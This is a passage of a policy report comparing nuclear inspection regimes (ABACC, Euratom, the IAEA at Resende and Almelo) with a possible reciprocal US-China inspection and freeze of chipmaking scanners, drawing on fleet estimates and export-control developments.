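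Because each country inspects the other, Argentines did the 387 days of work in Brazil, averaging about 14 days for each inspector called up, while the Brazilians averaged about six. Argentina and Brazil have the same rights and pay the same share, but the amount of inspection each receives depends on what its plants are doing. An agreement on scanners could also apply the same rules to both countries while letting the number of visits differ.

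The total has not grown much over the years. Marzo and colleagues reported 562 inspector-days in 1994 and 626 in 1996. For 2025, ABACC lists 119 inspections, 98 inspectors and 75 facilities on its website, but does not break the inspections down by country or type.

ABACC's Secretariat found no evidence in 2024 that Argentina or Brazil had broken its commitments. But ABACC was judging the two governments that fund it, and counts of inspections and seals do not show whether ABACC would have caught a determined cheat. The IAEA's separate conclusions give outsiders a better reason to believe the finding, although the IAEA has not always been satisfied with what Brazil let it see.

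### The covered centrifuges at Resende

In 2000 Brazil's state nuclear fuel company, INB, signed a contract with the navy for a commercial-scale enrichment plant at Resende, using centrifuges the navy had designed. IAEA inspectors visited early in 2004, while the plant was still under construction. According to the news agency ANBA, the Brazilian government said the inspectors had seen the whole installation except the centrifuge area, which it had closed to protect the technology. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil Permits Greater IAEA Inspection* reports that inspectors returned in April and that Brazil again barred them from viewing many of the centrifuge components.

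According to Squassoni and Fite's *Brazil as Litmus Test*, Brazil wanted to hide the design of its centrifuges, which turned on two magnetic bearings instead of the usual one. Brazil believed this gave it a commercial advantage. It reportedly feared it would have only two hours to cover the sensitive parts before foreign inspectors came in, so it wanted to keep them covered. The IAEA wanted full visual access to the cascade hall to make sure nobody was diverting uranium.

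The IAEA had for several years let Brazil's navy cover a group of centrifuges at a smaller pilot plant. Brazil could cite this precedent and ask why inspectors who could vouch for that plant without seeing the machines needed to see them at Resende. But other countries had accepted closer inspection, and Carnegie Endowment (2004) pointed out that the IAEA was already inspecting ten other centrifuge facilities.

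The technical objection to the covers concerned the plant's capacity. Inspectors who cannot see the machines can only measure what goes in and what comes out, and calculate the rest. Iran Watch's *Brazil's Nuclear Puzzle* warned that a hidden connection could let Brazil stockpile enriched uranium while inspectors thought the plant was just inefficient. Low declared output would not look like a violation, because no rule required Brazil to produce a particular amount.

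Suppose the centrifuges in the earlier example could process 120 tonnes of feed a year, but the operator declared only 100. The hidden capacity could make another 2.2 tonnes of product enriched to 4 per cent, containing 89 kilograms of uranium-235. That is more than the 75 kilograms that the IAEA aims to detect within a year. If a fab hid the top speed of its scanners, inspectors would be similarly unsure how many wafers it could print.

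Some observers thought Resende could make enough highly enriched uranium for six bombs a year, which Brazil vigorously denied, while Iran Watch wrote of dozens. There were also rumours that the covers hid a foreign design, perhaps from Germany or Pakistan, although Brazil's science minister insisted that the technology was entirely Brazilian. Suspicion was worse because the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had just admitted selling centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, and Iran's hidden enrichment programme had recently come to light.

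On 19 October 2004 Brazil let IAEA inspectors see the pipes and valves of the centrifuges, but not other components. Five weeks later the IAEA's director-general, Mohamed ElBaradei, announced an agreement in principle. He was confident that it would allow "credible inspections" while protecting Brazil's commercial secrets. The Arms Control Association's *Brazil, IAEA Reach Inspection Agreement* (2005) describes the deal as the IAEA accepting Brazil's proposal.

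Neither side published the details. According to Squassoni and Fite, Brazil could keep the bearings covered in the first of the plant's four modules but had to redesign the centrifuge casings for the later ones. The new casings would presumably hide the bearings and leave the rest of the hall open to view. The plan also added seals and cameras at the points where uranium gas entered and left the cascades.

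This was a reasonable trade if the aim was to detect diversion. An operator who wants to make extra product still has to bring uranium in and take it out, and inspectors could now watch both points and see the pipes between them. They didn't need to know the shape of a bearing to track where the uranium went. The deal was weaker on capacity. Squassoni and Fite noted in 2005 that the secrecy still left the plant's actual efficiency unknown, so inspectors would depend heavily on the cameras and seals to rule out undeclared production.

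Brazil inaugurated the plant in May 2006. The people who once kept inspectors away from the centrifuges now help with their training. ABACC (2025) reports that six of its inspectors and six from the IAEA took a course in December 2025 on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants. Part of the course took place at Resende, and the speakers included staff from INB and the navy's technology centre.

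## How does Euratom inspect both nuclear-armed and other states?

Euratom applies one set of inspection rules to civil nuclear plants in France, which has nuclear weapons, and in the other 26 EU countries, which have none. Until the end of 2020 it applied them in Britain too, so for almost half a century two nuclear-armed states accepted the same inspectors. In that respect Euratom is a closer match for the United States and China than ABACC is. But its inspectors check only civil material, and neither France nor Britain had to limit its weapons to take part.

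### Why six countries accepted inspectors

Belgium, France, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and West Germany signed the Euratom treaty on 25 March 1957. Europe was short of energy, and the six wanted to build up a nuclear industry quickly. They needed nuclear material from the United States, then the world's largest supplier, which would export it only for civilian use and only if it stayed traceable. These conditions were the main reason for the treaty's safeguards, according to Anne-Friederike Mildenstein, a legal officer at the European Commission, writing in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 114* (2026). Another reason was to prevent West Germany from developing nuclear weapons.

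West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons on its territory, and Euratom gave its neighbours a way to check that it kept the promise. West Germany probably found inspections easier to accept because the same inspectors would visit French and Belgian plants. Euratom's founding members were also more equal at the start than they later became, since France did not test its first bomb until 1960.

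In 1957 Washington was offering nuclear material, and the Europeans could meet its conditions with their own inspectors. Two decades later, the loss of American supplies helped to push Argentina and Brazil towards enriching uranium themselves.

### Straight from the operator to the Commission

The inspectors' powers come from Chapter VII of the treaty, set out in Euratom's *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016). Anyone who sets up or runs a nuclear plant must declare its basic technical characteristics to the Commission. Operators must also keep records of the nuclear material they use, produce or transport. They report directly to the Commission and notify their own government that they have done so, so the government cannot alter or withhold a report before it reaches the Commission. Under ordinary IAEA safeguards it could, because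 the state does the reporting.

The Commission recruits Euratom's inspectors. It must consult a country's government before sending an inspector there for the first time, and that consultation covers all the inspector's later visits. The IAEA, by contrast, must get consent from both Euratom and the state concerned for each of its inspectors.

After showing their credentials, Commission inspectors have access "at all times" to all places and data, and to everyone whose job involves safeguarded material or equipment, but only as far as safeguards require. The government may send officials along, who must not delay the inspectors. The treaty sets no notice period, so inspectors may arrive unannounced.

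If anyone opposes an inspection, the Commission asks the president of the EU's Court of Justice for an order, and the president must decide within three days. If waiting would be dangerous, the Commission can issue the order itself and seek the court's approval afterwards. The national authorities must then ensure that the inspectors have access. The Commission can also punish operators who break the rules.

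Plant operators must also get Euratom's approval for the techniques they use to chemically process used reactor fuel, the step that can separate plutonium. The IAEA has no comparable power over operators.

Mildenstein, in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency bulletin, calls the Commission's powers unique at the international level. She works for the Commission, but the treaty text supports her claim. Those powers depend on a court whose orders every member has agreed to carry out. The United States and China share no such court, and it is hard to imagine either sending its own police to open a fab on a foreign judge's orders.

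### Where the inspectors must stop

The Euratom treaty requires the Commission to satisfy itself that nobody diverts nuclear material from its intended use "as declared by the users". Under the NPT, the test is instead whether the use is peaceful. The Euratom treaty also forbids the Commission to discriminate according to what the material is for. These rules allowed France to join in 1957 without giving up the option of building a bomb.

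The treaty exempts material for defence needs from safeguards while an operator is specially processing it, and once it is in a military establishment under an operational plan. Suppose a French company holds ten tonnes of uranium for reactor fuel. Commission inspectors can count it, weigh it and check the company's books. If France assigns two of those tonnes to defence, the inspectors can still account for the other eight, but they cannot follow the two. A German company could not make such a transfer, because Germany has promised under the NPT not to have nuclear weapons.

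Some plants handle both civil and defence material. The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (Euratom) 2025/974 on the application of Euratom safeguards* (2025) sets the current rules for them and names France as the only "nuclear-weapon Member State". A French plant that works only for defence is exempt. A plant that handles both civil material and material that may go to defence, whether alternately or at the same time, must still declare its technical characteristics, though it may leave out details for reasons of national security. The accounting rules apply to all the civil material in these plants. For material that France might later assign to defence, the Commission and the French government agree how far the rules apply.

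Euratom treats its members' civil nuclear industries much alike, and the Commission has formally warned operators in France and Britain as well as in Spain. But the states are unequal, because only a nuclear-armed member can withdraw material from inspection. Their agreements with the IAEA also differ. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *EURATOM* (2015) lists three: one for the members without nuclear weapons, one for Britain and one for France. The first covers all of those members' peaceful nuclear material. Under the French agreement, in force since 1981, IAEA inspectors visit only certain civil plants.

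The defence exclusion would do far more damage in an agreement on scanners than it does in Euratom. Euratom can tolerate it because it exists to protect the civil fuel supply from diversion, and has never tried to limit French weapons. If the United States or China could exempt a fab by assigning it to defence, that fab could print as many AI chips as its scanners allowed, and the chips would work just as well in a commercial data centre. The French mixed plants suggest a narrower exception. Both countries could declare every scanner, including those in military fabs, and inspectors could accept less detail about what the military scanners were printing. That would protect a cap on the number of scanners, but not on their output.

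### A decade at the door of the cascade hall

Euratom's members also had to decide what inspectors could see inside the most secret civil plants. In the 1970 Treaty of Almelo, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed to develop uranium centrifuges together. The design was commercially valuable and could also have helped another country make a bomb. Soon the plants were subject to inspection by the IAEA as well as Euratom.

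*Hexapartite Safeguards for Enrichment Plants*, part of an oral history from the American national laboratory PNNL, records a dispute at the Dutch plant in Almelo. Inspectors announced that they wanted to enter, and the plant refused. "All hell breaks loose," recalls a former IAEA negotiator identified only as Demetrius. The inspectors could work outside the cascade hall, but from there they could not assure anyone that the plant was not diverting uranium or enriching it too far.

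Disputes of this kind delayed agreement on a standard way to inspect centrifuge plants for more than ten years. The Hexapartite Safeguards Project produced one in the early 1980s. Six countries took part (the three Almelo partners, the United States, Japan and Australia), along with the IAEA and Euratom.

The three partners struggled throughout the first year to form a common position, and sometimes failed, according to *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (Walker, 2017), which draws on documents released by the American, British and German governments. By late 1981 Britain and West Germany feared that the Dutch would make their own deal with the inspectors over Almelo. Walker accepts that the partnership may have slowed the talks, but thinks that shared ownership and limited access together did more against proliferation than a quicker Dutch deal would have. The partners were allies who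 already shared the technology they were protecting, whereas Washington and Beijing would start with much less trust and a large technical gap in scanners.

### What could an inspector learn by going in?

The American delegation tried to answer this systematically. Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981), in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, studied a centrifuge plant that the United States was planning at Portsmouth, Ohio. They combined possible instruments, places and purposes into 290 options, cut these to 84 that looked feasible, and ended with ten example strategies, though they had not yet shown that any of them would work.

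The first concern was highly enriched uranium, because the plant's other products could not be used directly in a weapon. An inspector inside the centrifuge hall might find altered pipework, unexpected cylinders, or the highly enriched uranium itself. But being there would not help her catch someone removing uranium from the building. She also could not see whether the centrifuges were making extra low-enriched uranium, presumably because they would look the same as usual.

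A walk through a fab would have the same limitation, because inspectors could check the number and type of scanners better than their output.

Gordon and colleagues also looked for ways to keep inspectors away from secrets. In one approach, inspectors would install a radiation monitor in the hall and check its signals from elsewhere on the site, while plant staff maintained it by swapping sealed parts. In another, staff would carry a sealed instrument around the hall while the inspector waited outside. The inspector would need proof of where they had taken it and whether they had used it correctly. Gordon and colleagues thought this option was the most difficult and doubted it was practical.

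### Two hours' notice

The project settled on letting inspectors in, but only occasionally and without warning. According to Durst and colleagues, as of 2009 the IAEA entered cascade halls with restricted access four to fourteen times a year, on dates the country could not predict. It usually expected to be inside within two hours of asking.

Two hours is long enough to cover a control screen or lock away a drawing, but probably far too short to rebuild the pipework of a hall and remove every trace of highly enriched uranium. The weak point is that some countries do not allow these visits at night, at weekends or on holidays, so an operator there would know that nobody was coming between Friday evening and Monday morning.

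Durst and colleagues describe the checks in the middle column below. The last column is inference from how centrifuge plants work.

| What an operator might try | What inspectors do in the hall | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|
| Connect cascades in series to enrich uranium further | Trace the pipes and compare them with earlier photographs | Pipes that staff put back before the visit |
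| Make highly enriched uranium | Measure radiation from the main pipes and wipe surfaces for dust | A short run in a part of the hall they did not test |
| Add or remove uranium inside the hall | Look for undeclared cylinders and connections | Equipment that staff took away in time |
| Make extra reactor fuel with the machines as they are | Little that would help | The whole run, unless checks on cylinders reveal it |

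Inspectors can do all this without seeing inside a centrifuge. Durst and colleagues state that the IAEA does not need to verify the internal details of the rotors, bearings, scoops (the small tubes that draw off the gas) or housings. Those parts determine how well one machine separates uranium. But to make weapons-grade material, an operator has to pass the gas through many more stages, which would probably leave evidence in the pipes and cylinders. Inspectors cannot tell from the outside how efficient the machines are, which was also the unsolved problem at Resende.

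To protect the plants' secrets, national authorities also generally keep surveillance cameras out of the halls and seldom let inspectors take gas samples there, so inspectors sample dust instead. The reference photographs stay at the plant in an enclosure that the IAEA and the national authority have both sealed, so the plant cannot secretly replace them.

Designers can make inspection easier for both sides. Durst and colleagues advise them to run the pipes overhead in plain view, label them by colour, and avoid basements or other hidden spaces next to the hall. They also suggest shielding instrument displays that would reveal how the process runs. A new fab could similarly give inspectors a clear view of every scanner bay while screening off the most sensitive settings.

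Most of the inspection effort goes into the cylinders, outside the hall. The IAEA inspects either monthly on a schedule or three to six times a year at short notice, and also carries out an annual stocktaking that can occupy ten inspectors for five days. It weighs and measures a random selection of cylinders, aiming for a 50 per cent chance of detection. The operator's routine records help. Urenco, the company that grew out of the Almelo partnership, weighs its filled product cylinders to satisfy the accounting rules of Euratom, the IAEA and the American nuclear regulator, according to its *2025 annual report*.

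### A much bigger system than ABACC

In 2016 Euratom had more than 130 inspectors, who made 1,167 inspections, almost 10 per cent of them unannounced. It monitored about 700 installations and more than 1,500 holders of small quantities of nuclear material. ABACC now monitors 75 facilities. It made far fewer inspections in 2024, about 15 per cent of them unannounced.

Euratom gives notice of most inspections because it is technically difficult to divert material from many kinds of plant, such as power reactors. In 2020 its inspectors made 82 visits that were unannounced or had no more than 48 hours' notice, and in 2021 they made 62.

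Euratom carried out about 60 per cent of its 2016 inspections jointly with the IAEA. The two agencies once duplicated much of each other's work. At plants handling low-enriched uranium, for example, the IAEA used to send as many inspectors as Euratom, just to watch Euratom's inspectors. In 1992 the agencies adopted the principle of "one job, one person", under which they share instruments and laboratories but each reaches its own conclusions. Joint work still makes surprise inspections harder. The IAEA may give only 24 to 48 hours' notice of some random inspections that Euratom must attend, so Euratom keeps inspectors on stand-by.

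Euratom is weaker at finding undeclared plants. Its inspectors mainly check declared material and designs against what they find, and Mildenstein notes that they do not routinely take environmental samples. ABACC's inspectors do collect dust samples, although their budget is much smaller. The IAEA's Additional Protocol, which took effect in April 2004 in all the countries then in the EU, was meant to address Euratom's weakness in finding undeclared plants.

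### The 2025 regulation

The treaty has barely changed since 1957, but the Commission updates the detailed rules from time to time. A 2022 review found that the 2005 rules had become less effective as technology and the nuclear industry changed. The new regulation took effect on 6 July 2025. The European Commission (2025) describes it as less burdensome for holders of small amounts of nuclear material and better suited to new kinds of installation, such as novel reactors and deep underground waste stores.

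The most useful change for a scanner agreement is to the timing of design declarations. The operator of a large new plant must now send a preliminary declaration as soon as it has settled the main design options. It must send the Commission basic details, such as the plant's purpose and capacity, no later than when it first applies for a construction licence. The full technical declaration is due at least 200 days before the first nuclear material arrives. The Commission's inspectors then have six months to send their first comments, including on the plant's essential equipment. If the operator later wants to change the layout significantly, it must declare the change at least 20 days before work starts.

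Under a similar rule for fabs, inspectors would know how many scanner bays to expect before the machines arrived. They could also plan counters and cameras while the fab was still being designed, which should be cheaper than shutting down a clean room to install them.

Reports must now be electronic, although some new formats do not apply until October 2028. The regulation does not change the inspectors' right of entry, because that right comes from the treaty.

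### What Britain had to replace

Britain left Euratom along with the EU on 31 January 2020, but the old arrangements continued until the end of that year. Britain then needed its own inspection system because the Commission's inspectors no longer had authority there. Parliament had prepared the legal basis in 2018, and ONR, the national nuclear regulator, took over the inspections.

Britain also needed new agreements with the IAEA, since Euratom had been a party to the old ones. Britain's own additional protocol requires the agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets and to keep its activities to the minimum needed (UK government, 2024). Euratom's nuclear trade agreements no longer covered Britain either, so Britain had to make its own arrangements with supplier countries. Euratom now has cooperation agreements with Britain and eight other non-member countries.

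As a nuclear-weapon state, Britain had no duty under the NPT to accept inspection of its civil plants. It replaced Euratom's inspection system anyway, probably in large part because its nuclear trade depended on assurances to other countries. The six founders had accepted inspectors in 1957 for much the same reason. If the United States or China left a scanner agreement, it would lose nothing comparable unless the two had made something valuable, such as the supply of machines or spare parts, conditional on continued inspection.

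## How unequal are the two sides' lithography machines, and what would reciprocal inspection mean?

No EUV scanner is known to be making chips in China, while 314 are running elsewhere. China does have advanced DUV scanners, probably several hundred. If an agreement covered only EUV, almost all the inspectors would therefore go to the American side. If it also covered DUV, many would go to China.

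### Where the scanners are

The figure of 314 comes from an internal ASML presentation that Bloomberg described in June 2026. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML denies US government report that its EUV chipmaking tool was shipped* (2026), the presentation also lists 26 retired EUV machines and places none of the combined 340 in China. ASML is in the best position to count the machines because it built them all and helps keep them running. But it was responding to an American accusation, and nobody outside the company has published a check of its figures.

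There seems to be no public breakdown of EUV machines by country, but DIGITIMES (2024), a Taiwanese technology newspaper, reported that TSMC had 56 per cent of those installed worldwide. If that share still holds, TSMC runs about 176 of the 314, most of them in Taiwan and some in Arizona. The other 138 or so would belong mainly to Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and to Intel in the United States and Ireland. The chipmaker Rapidus recently announced that it had installed Japan's first EUV machine for mass production (TechPowerUp, *News Posts matching #ASML*).

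The DUV scanners that matter for AI chips are the immersion type, which print finer patterns by putting a layer of purified water between the lens and the wafer. ASML makes nearly all of these too, and Japan's Nikon makes a few. Even rough national totals are missing for countries other than China.

### China's DUV stockpile

*The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026) puts China's fleet at "several hundred" immersion machines. Such figures are rough, as the paper's estimate for 2024 shows. ASML shipped 374 DUV scanners worldwide that year, including 129 immersion machines. The paper estimates that about 90 of the 129 went to China, based on Chinese buyers' 70 per cent share of ASML's immersion sales rather than a count of machines delivered.

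AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, also estimates in *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* that China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. If these were all immersion machines, the two estimates are consistent, and half of the four-year total arrived in 2024. Neither figure includes machines that China bought before 2021 or after 2024, so a fleet of several hundred is plausible, but the true number could easily be a hundred higher or lower than any single guess.

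| Place | EUV scanners | Immersion DUV scanners | Basis and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | None from ASML; one prototype | Several hundred | ASML's own count for EUV; rough estimates from sales for DUV |
| Taiwan | Perhaps 150 to 175 | No public figure | Inferred from TSMC's 2023 share, which may have changed |
| South Korea | No public figure | No public figure | Samsung and SK Hynix share the remaining 138 or so with Intel and others |
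| United States | No public figure | No public figure | Intel's machines, plus those TSMC has moved to Arizona |
| Japan | At least one | No public figure | Rapidus's announcement |
| Europe | No public figure | No public figure | Intel's Irish fab and research centres |

The number of machines is also a poor guide to how many AI chips a country makes. By Fedasiuk and Torres's figures, one immersion scanner running nonstop for a year could make 2.4 million wafer passes, so 90 of them could make 216 million. A seven-nanometre chip needs more than 80 lithography steps, and a DUV fab must repeat the dozen or so most critical ones two to four times. At roughly 100 passes per wafer, the 90 machines could process about two million wafers a year. Fedasiuk and Torres say several million, which is possible if the fabs print the simpler layers on older scanners.

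Yet they also estimate China's present output at only 1 to 2 per cent of the American-led chip industry's capacity. Scanners stop for repairs, many of them print memory or car chips, and on SMIC's five-nanometre process as few as one chip in five may work. Fedasiuk and Torres want tighter export controls, so they have a reason to stress what the fleet could do. Still, an American inspector would most want to understand the gap between two million wafers and actual production.

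### China's own scanners

China has begun to build immersion scanners itself. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis company, cites a report in *The Information* of plans to ship about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027 to the chipmakers SMIC, CXMT and Hua Hong. Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* identifies the manufacturer as a state-owned company founded in 2023, though the name comes from a single anonymous source. Five machines would be less than 4 per cent of the roughly 130 that ASML expects to ship this year. Each machine also needs light-sensitive chemicals, lasers and wafer-coating equipment, and Chinese suppliers lag badly in all three.

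China is further from producing EUV machines. Reuters' *Beijing's secret project recruits ex-Western engineers to reverse-engineer EUV chips* (2025) reported that former ASML engineers had finished a prototype in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen in early 2025. It filled nearly a whole factory floor and could produce EUV light but not working chips. WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026) reported that senior Huawei executive Richard Yu confirmed in October 2026 that China was developing its own EUV lithography.

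The same month, a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed an EUV light source that it said was 90 per cent Chinese-made. It produces 15 watts, and *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* (Li, 2026) says mass production is three to five years away. A light source is only one part of a scanner. Experts interviewed for *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) doubted that China could build a viable EUV machine within ten years. One of them, Ahn Jin-ho of Hanyang University in Seoul, suspected that such announcements were partly meant to persuade Washington that its export restrictions were pointless.

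AI Futures Project used ASML's history to estimate dates for China's progress in lithography. It judged China's 2025 EUV prototype to be roughly as advanced as the demonstration machines ASML shipped between 2006 and 2008. ASML's customers needed another 12 to 14 years to reach commercial five-nanometre production. At the same pace, China would get there between 2037 and 2039. A cruder method, counting from the start of each side's EUV effort, gives 2038 to 2044. For immersion DUV machines that can make seven-nanometre chips on a commercial scale, the two methods together give 2032 to 2038.

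These dates rest on the history of one company. China already knows which of ASML's approaches worked, has hired some of ASML's engineers, and can take its older machines apart. AI may also shorten the research. AI Futures Project calls this effect a large source of uncertainty and leaves it out of its base rates. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that by 2030 China would have fully home-made DUV machines, and EUV machines not yet in commercial use. An agreement meant to last ten years would have to allow for either forecast being right.

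### The alleged EUV machine

In June 2026, Bloomberg reported that in a series of meetings with ASML's leaders, the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had raised the American suspicion that an EUV machine had reached China. *ASML denies selling EUV chipmaking tool to China*, by Shah, Dey and Peverieri for Reuters, quotes the company's reply: "ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China". ASML added that it had never sent China any part or equipment specially designed for one.

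American officials told Bloomberg that they had information about exports of related equipment, including systems for transporting EUV machines, but would not show it. ASML's case rests partly on its own monitoring. Working machines send ASML data continuously, so it should notice if one stops, and customers cannot dismantle and move a machine without ASML's help. SMIC once bought an EUV machine, but it never left the Netherlands.

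ASML's denial is more convincing than the accusation, because it is specific and the accusers have published nothing. The denial is probably weakest on the 26 retired machines, which presumably no longer send data. AI Futures Project notes that the Shenzhen prototype reportedly contains parts salvaged from older ASML machines. A register of scanners would therefore have to track each machine until its destruction, much as nuclear inspectors treat an enrichment plant as operable until its essential equipment is gone.

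A single smuggled scanner would not give China an EUV industry. As Gilli and colleagues explain, the machine would still depend on Japanese chemicals tuned to it and on ASML engineers, who train for nearly a year before they may work on one alone. The affair matters more for what it shows about trust, because Washington and a company in an allied country disagreed about where a 180-tonne machine was and had no neutral body to ask.

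### Controls on sales and servicing

The Netherlands has blocked EUV sales to China since 2019, under American pressure. Controls on DUV came later and have more gaps. The United States restricted chipmaking equipment in 2022, and in January 2023 it informally agreed with Japan and the Netherlands to limit sales of the better lithography machines. But the Dutch did not extend their controls to the full range of advanced DUV equipment until September 2024, and Chinese firms stockpiled in the meantime. China can still import one capable immersion model, the NXT:1980Di, although the rules limit which fabs may receive it.

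Servicing may matter as much as sales, because a DUV scanner needs specialised maintenance about every six months. ASML does much of this work in China. Its former chief executive, Peter Wennink, has said the company can service most machines in China, but not with controlled spare parts of American origin.

A bill in Congress, the MATCH Act, would go further. Its first draft banned selling or servicing immersion DUV machines anywhere in China and gave allies 150 days to align their own controls before Washington acted alone. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in April 2026. In July its supporters moved to attach it to the annual defence bill, a step that Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, described as a new escalation. By mid-October the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the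 defence bill (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*).

In November, the Dutch government objected to the bill's reach over ASML, which it considered unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). ASML expects about a fifth of its revenue this year to come from China.

The bill's prospects improved sharply on 3 December. *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026) relayed the news that Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had backed it. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes his approval as the last one needed to add the bill to the defence package. By then, negotiators had softened the servicing ban to a requirement that ASML get American permission to service restricted machines in China. On 4 December 2026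 the MATCH Act was close to passing but not yet law.

### What would count as equal?

Two governments could agree to "reciprocal" inspection and mean different things by it: the same rules, the same number of inspections, the same share of sites, the same exposure of secrets, or the same gain in security. With fleets this different, an agreement could not deliver all five. The analysis below is inferred from the fleet figures and does not describe any government's position.

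Identical rules are the easiest to write. ABACC applies the same rules to Brazil and Argentina, even though Brazil receives far more inspection. But the choice of rule determines which side is inspected more. If inspectors could visit any fab with an EUV scanner, they would visit fabs in Taiwan, South Korea and Arizona but none in China. Beijing would call that a one-way inspection. If the rule covered immersion DUV as well, it would include several hundred Chinese machines, many of which print memory or car chips, and Beijing could object that inspectors were searching through ordinary industry.

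The number of visits raises a different problem. Suppose the United States declares 30 sites with scanners and China declares 90 (both numbers are invented). Inspectors choose sites at random and visit each at most once a year.

| Arrangement | United States (30 sites) | China (90 sites) |
|---|---|---|
| 12 visits to each side | 40% of sites; a given site waits 2.5 years on average | 13% of sites; a given site waits 7.5 years on average |
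| 20% of each side's sites | 6 visits; a given site waits 5 years on average | 18 visits; a given site waits 5 years on average |

If each country received 12 visits, the United States would object that a Chinese fab breaking the rules could expect to wait three times as long for an inspector as an American fab would. China would probably like this arrangement, and could point out that both countries were receiving the same number of foreign inspectors.

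If inspectors visited the same share of sites in each country every year, China would host 18 inspections and the United States six. Chinese officials would have to explain at home why their country had accepted three times as many inspections as its rival. They could also point out that most of the chips American firms use come from fabs in other countries, which would not count towards the 30 American sites. The United States might be dissatisfied too, because 72 Chinese sites would go unvisited each year, compared with 24 American ones.

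Both versions treat every site alike, which makes little sense if some have 50 immersion scanners and others have one old machine. Suppose 60 of the 90 Chinese sites have no scanner that could make an AI chip. China could ask to exempt them, and then 12 visits would cover 40 per cent of the relevant sites on each side. The Americans would worry that the exempt fabs were the ideal place to hide newer scanners. A sensible compromise would be to inspect those 60 sites less often. If inspectors made 12 visits a year to the 30 capable sites and three to the other 60, China would host 15 visits, only three more than the United States, and managers at the old fabs still couldn't rule out an inspection.

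Secrets are harder to balance, because each side has different ones. Scher and Thiergart include interviews with employees among the possible checks at a fab. A Chinese inspector with that right could question engineers who run EUV machines every day and have experience that China's own programme badly lacks. An American inspector in a Chinese fab would find less technology worth copying, but might learn which intermediaries supplied its spare parts, and the US government could then cut them off. Even a simple register of scanners would be risky for China, because it would show where every machine is while Washington is trying to control their servicing. China would probably demand a promise that neither side would use inspection data to enforce export controls, which would be hard for Washington to make and for China to check.

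Keeping the two sides' exposure equal might therefore require giving their inspectors different levels of access. Chinese inspectors might have to stay further from an EUV scanner than American inspectors would from a DUV one, and China would correctly object that the rules were no longer the same.

The gain in security matters most and is the hardest to measure. The United States mainly wants to know that China has no hidden EUV machine and is not making more AI chips than it admits. Inspection could partly answer both questions. China's main worry is presumably the size of the American lead, and confirming that the United States has hundreds of EUV scanners would not reduce that lead. Inspection would be worthwhile for China only as part of a deal that also limited American computing power or eased the controls on China's.

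### Are the allies' machines American?

That bargain would mean little if it covered only machines on American soil. TSMC of Taiwan makes most of the best AI chips and dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. Koopmanschap and Barten note that only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need: SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea, and Micron of the United States. An American AI company could respect a limit on American fabs and still buy as many chips as before.

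Governments could use several rules to decide which machines count. Counting by territory is simple, but it leaves out most of the EUV fleet. It would also raise the dispute over Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its own and would not agree to list as an American ally.

Counting scanners by customer is closer to what China cares about. If a Taiwanese fab had 20 EUV scanners and made 60 per cent of its wafers for American firms, 12 of the scanners would count as American. But the share would change with every large order, and the fab would have to show inspectors its customer list.

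A third way is to count the machines that Washington can control. American law already covers some foreign equipment because it contains American technology, and Fedasiuk and Torres point out that ASML's light sources come from Cymer, a California company. China could argue that if Washington claims the right to decide where Dutch scanners go and who may repair them, it should also be responsible for them under an agreement. The MATCH Act would strengthen that argument. Washington could reply that blocking a sale is not the same as running a fab, and the Dutch objections show that even allies contest its control.

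For an agreement about AI chips, China's argument seems better, because leaving out Taiwan and South Korea would exempt most of the production the agreement was supposed to limit. But including them would require the consent of their governments, which are not party to the rivalry and have their own reasons to refuse.

### Would China accept a freeze?

The simplest limit would freeze both sides' fleets at their present size, which would fix the EUV count at 314 to zero. China has been spending heavily to escape that position. The third phase of its main state chip fund has $48 billion to invest, and lithography is among its stated targets. Brazil's experience also suggests that China might resist a freeze, since Sarney's envoy spoke of accepting a nuclear freeze only after Brazil had scored its "equaliser" in enrichment, and China has not had an equivalent success in lithography.

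China could still have reason to accept a freeze. The gap in EUV machines grows each time ASML delivers another one, so a freeze would stop China from falling further behind. American firms and their suppliers would lose a great deal of planned growth, while China would give up EUV scanners that it may not be able to build until the late 2030s. If the deal also guaranteed parts and maintenance for China's DUV machines, it would protect a fleet that the MATCH Act puts at risk.

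However, a freeze would harm China beyond the loss of the machines themselves. AI Futures Project stresses that scanners improve by running real wafers in fabs, with the toolmaker and the chipmaker working closely together. A five-year freeze beginning in 2027 would end in 2032, at the early end of the project's forecast for commercial Chinese DUV machines. If the freeze kept the planned 20 machines out of fabs in 2027, it could delay commercial machines by years, and Chinese leaders would suspect that the delay was its purpose.

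A permanent freeze at today's numbers therefore looks unacceptable to Beijing. A temporary freeze might be negotiable if it let China keep testing its own scanners in a few declared fabs and guaranteed servicing for the machines it already has. Washington would have to give up some of the pressure that Congress is now trying to increase. But if servicing required American permission rather than being banned outright, the president could offer that permission as part of a deal.

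## Is an agreed cap harder to verify than a promise to abstain?

A cap is usually harder to verify than a ban. Finding one machine is enough to prove a violation of a ban, but if each side may keep 200, inspectors also have to count the others. A freeze on scanner fleets would be a cap of this kind. Depending on how negotiators write them, though, some caps are almost as simple to check as a ban.

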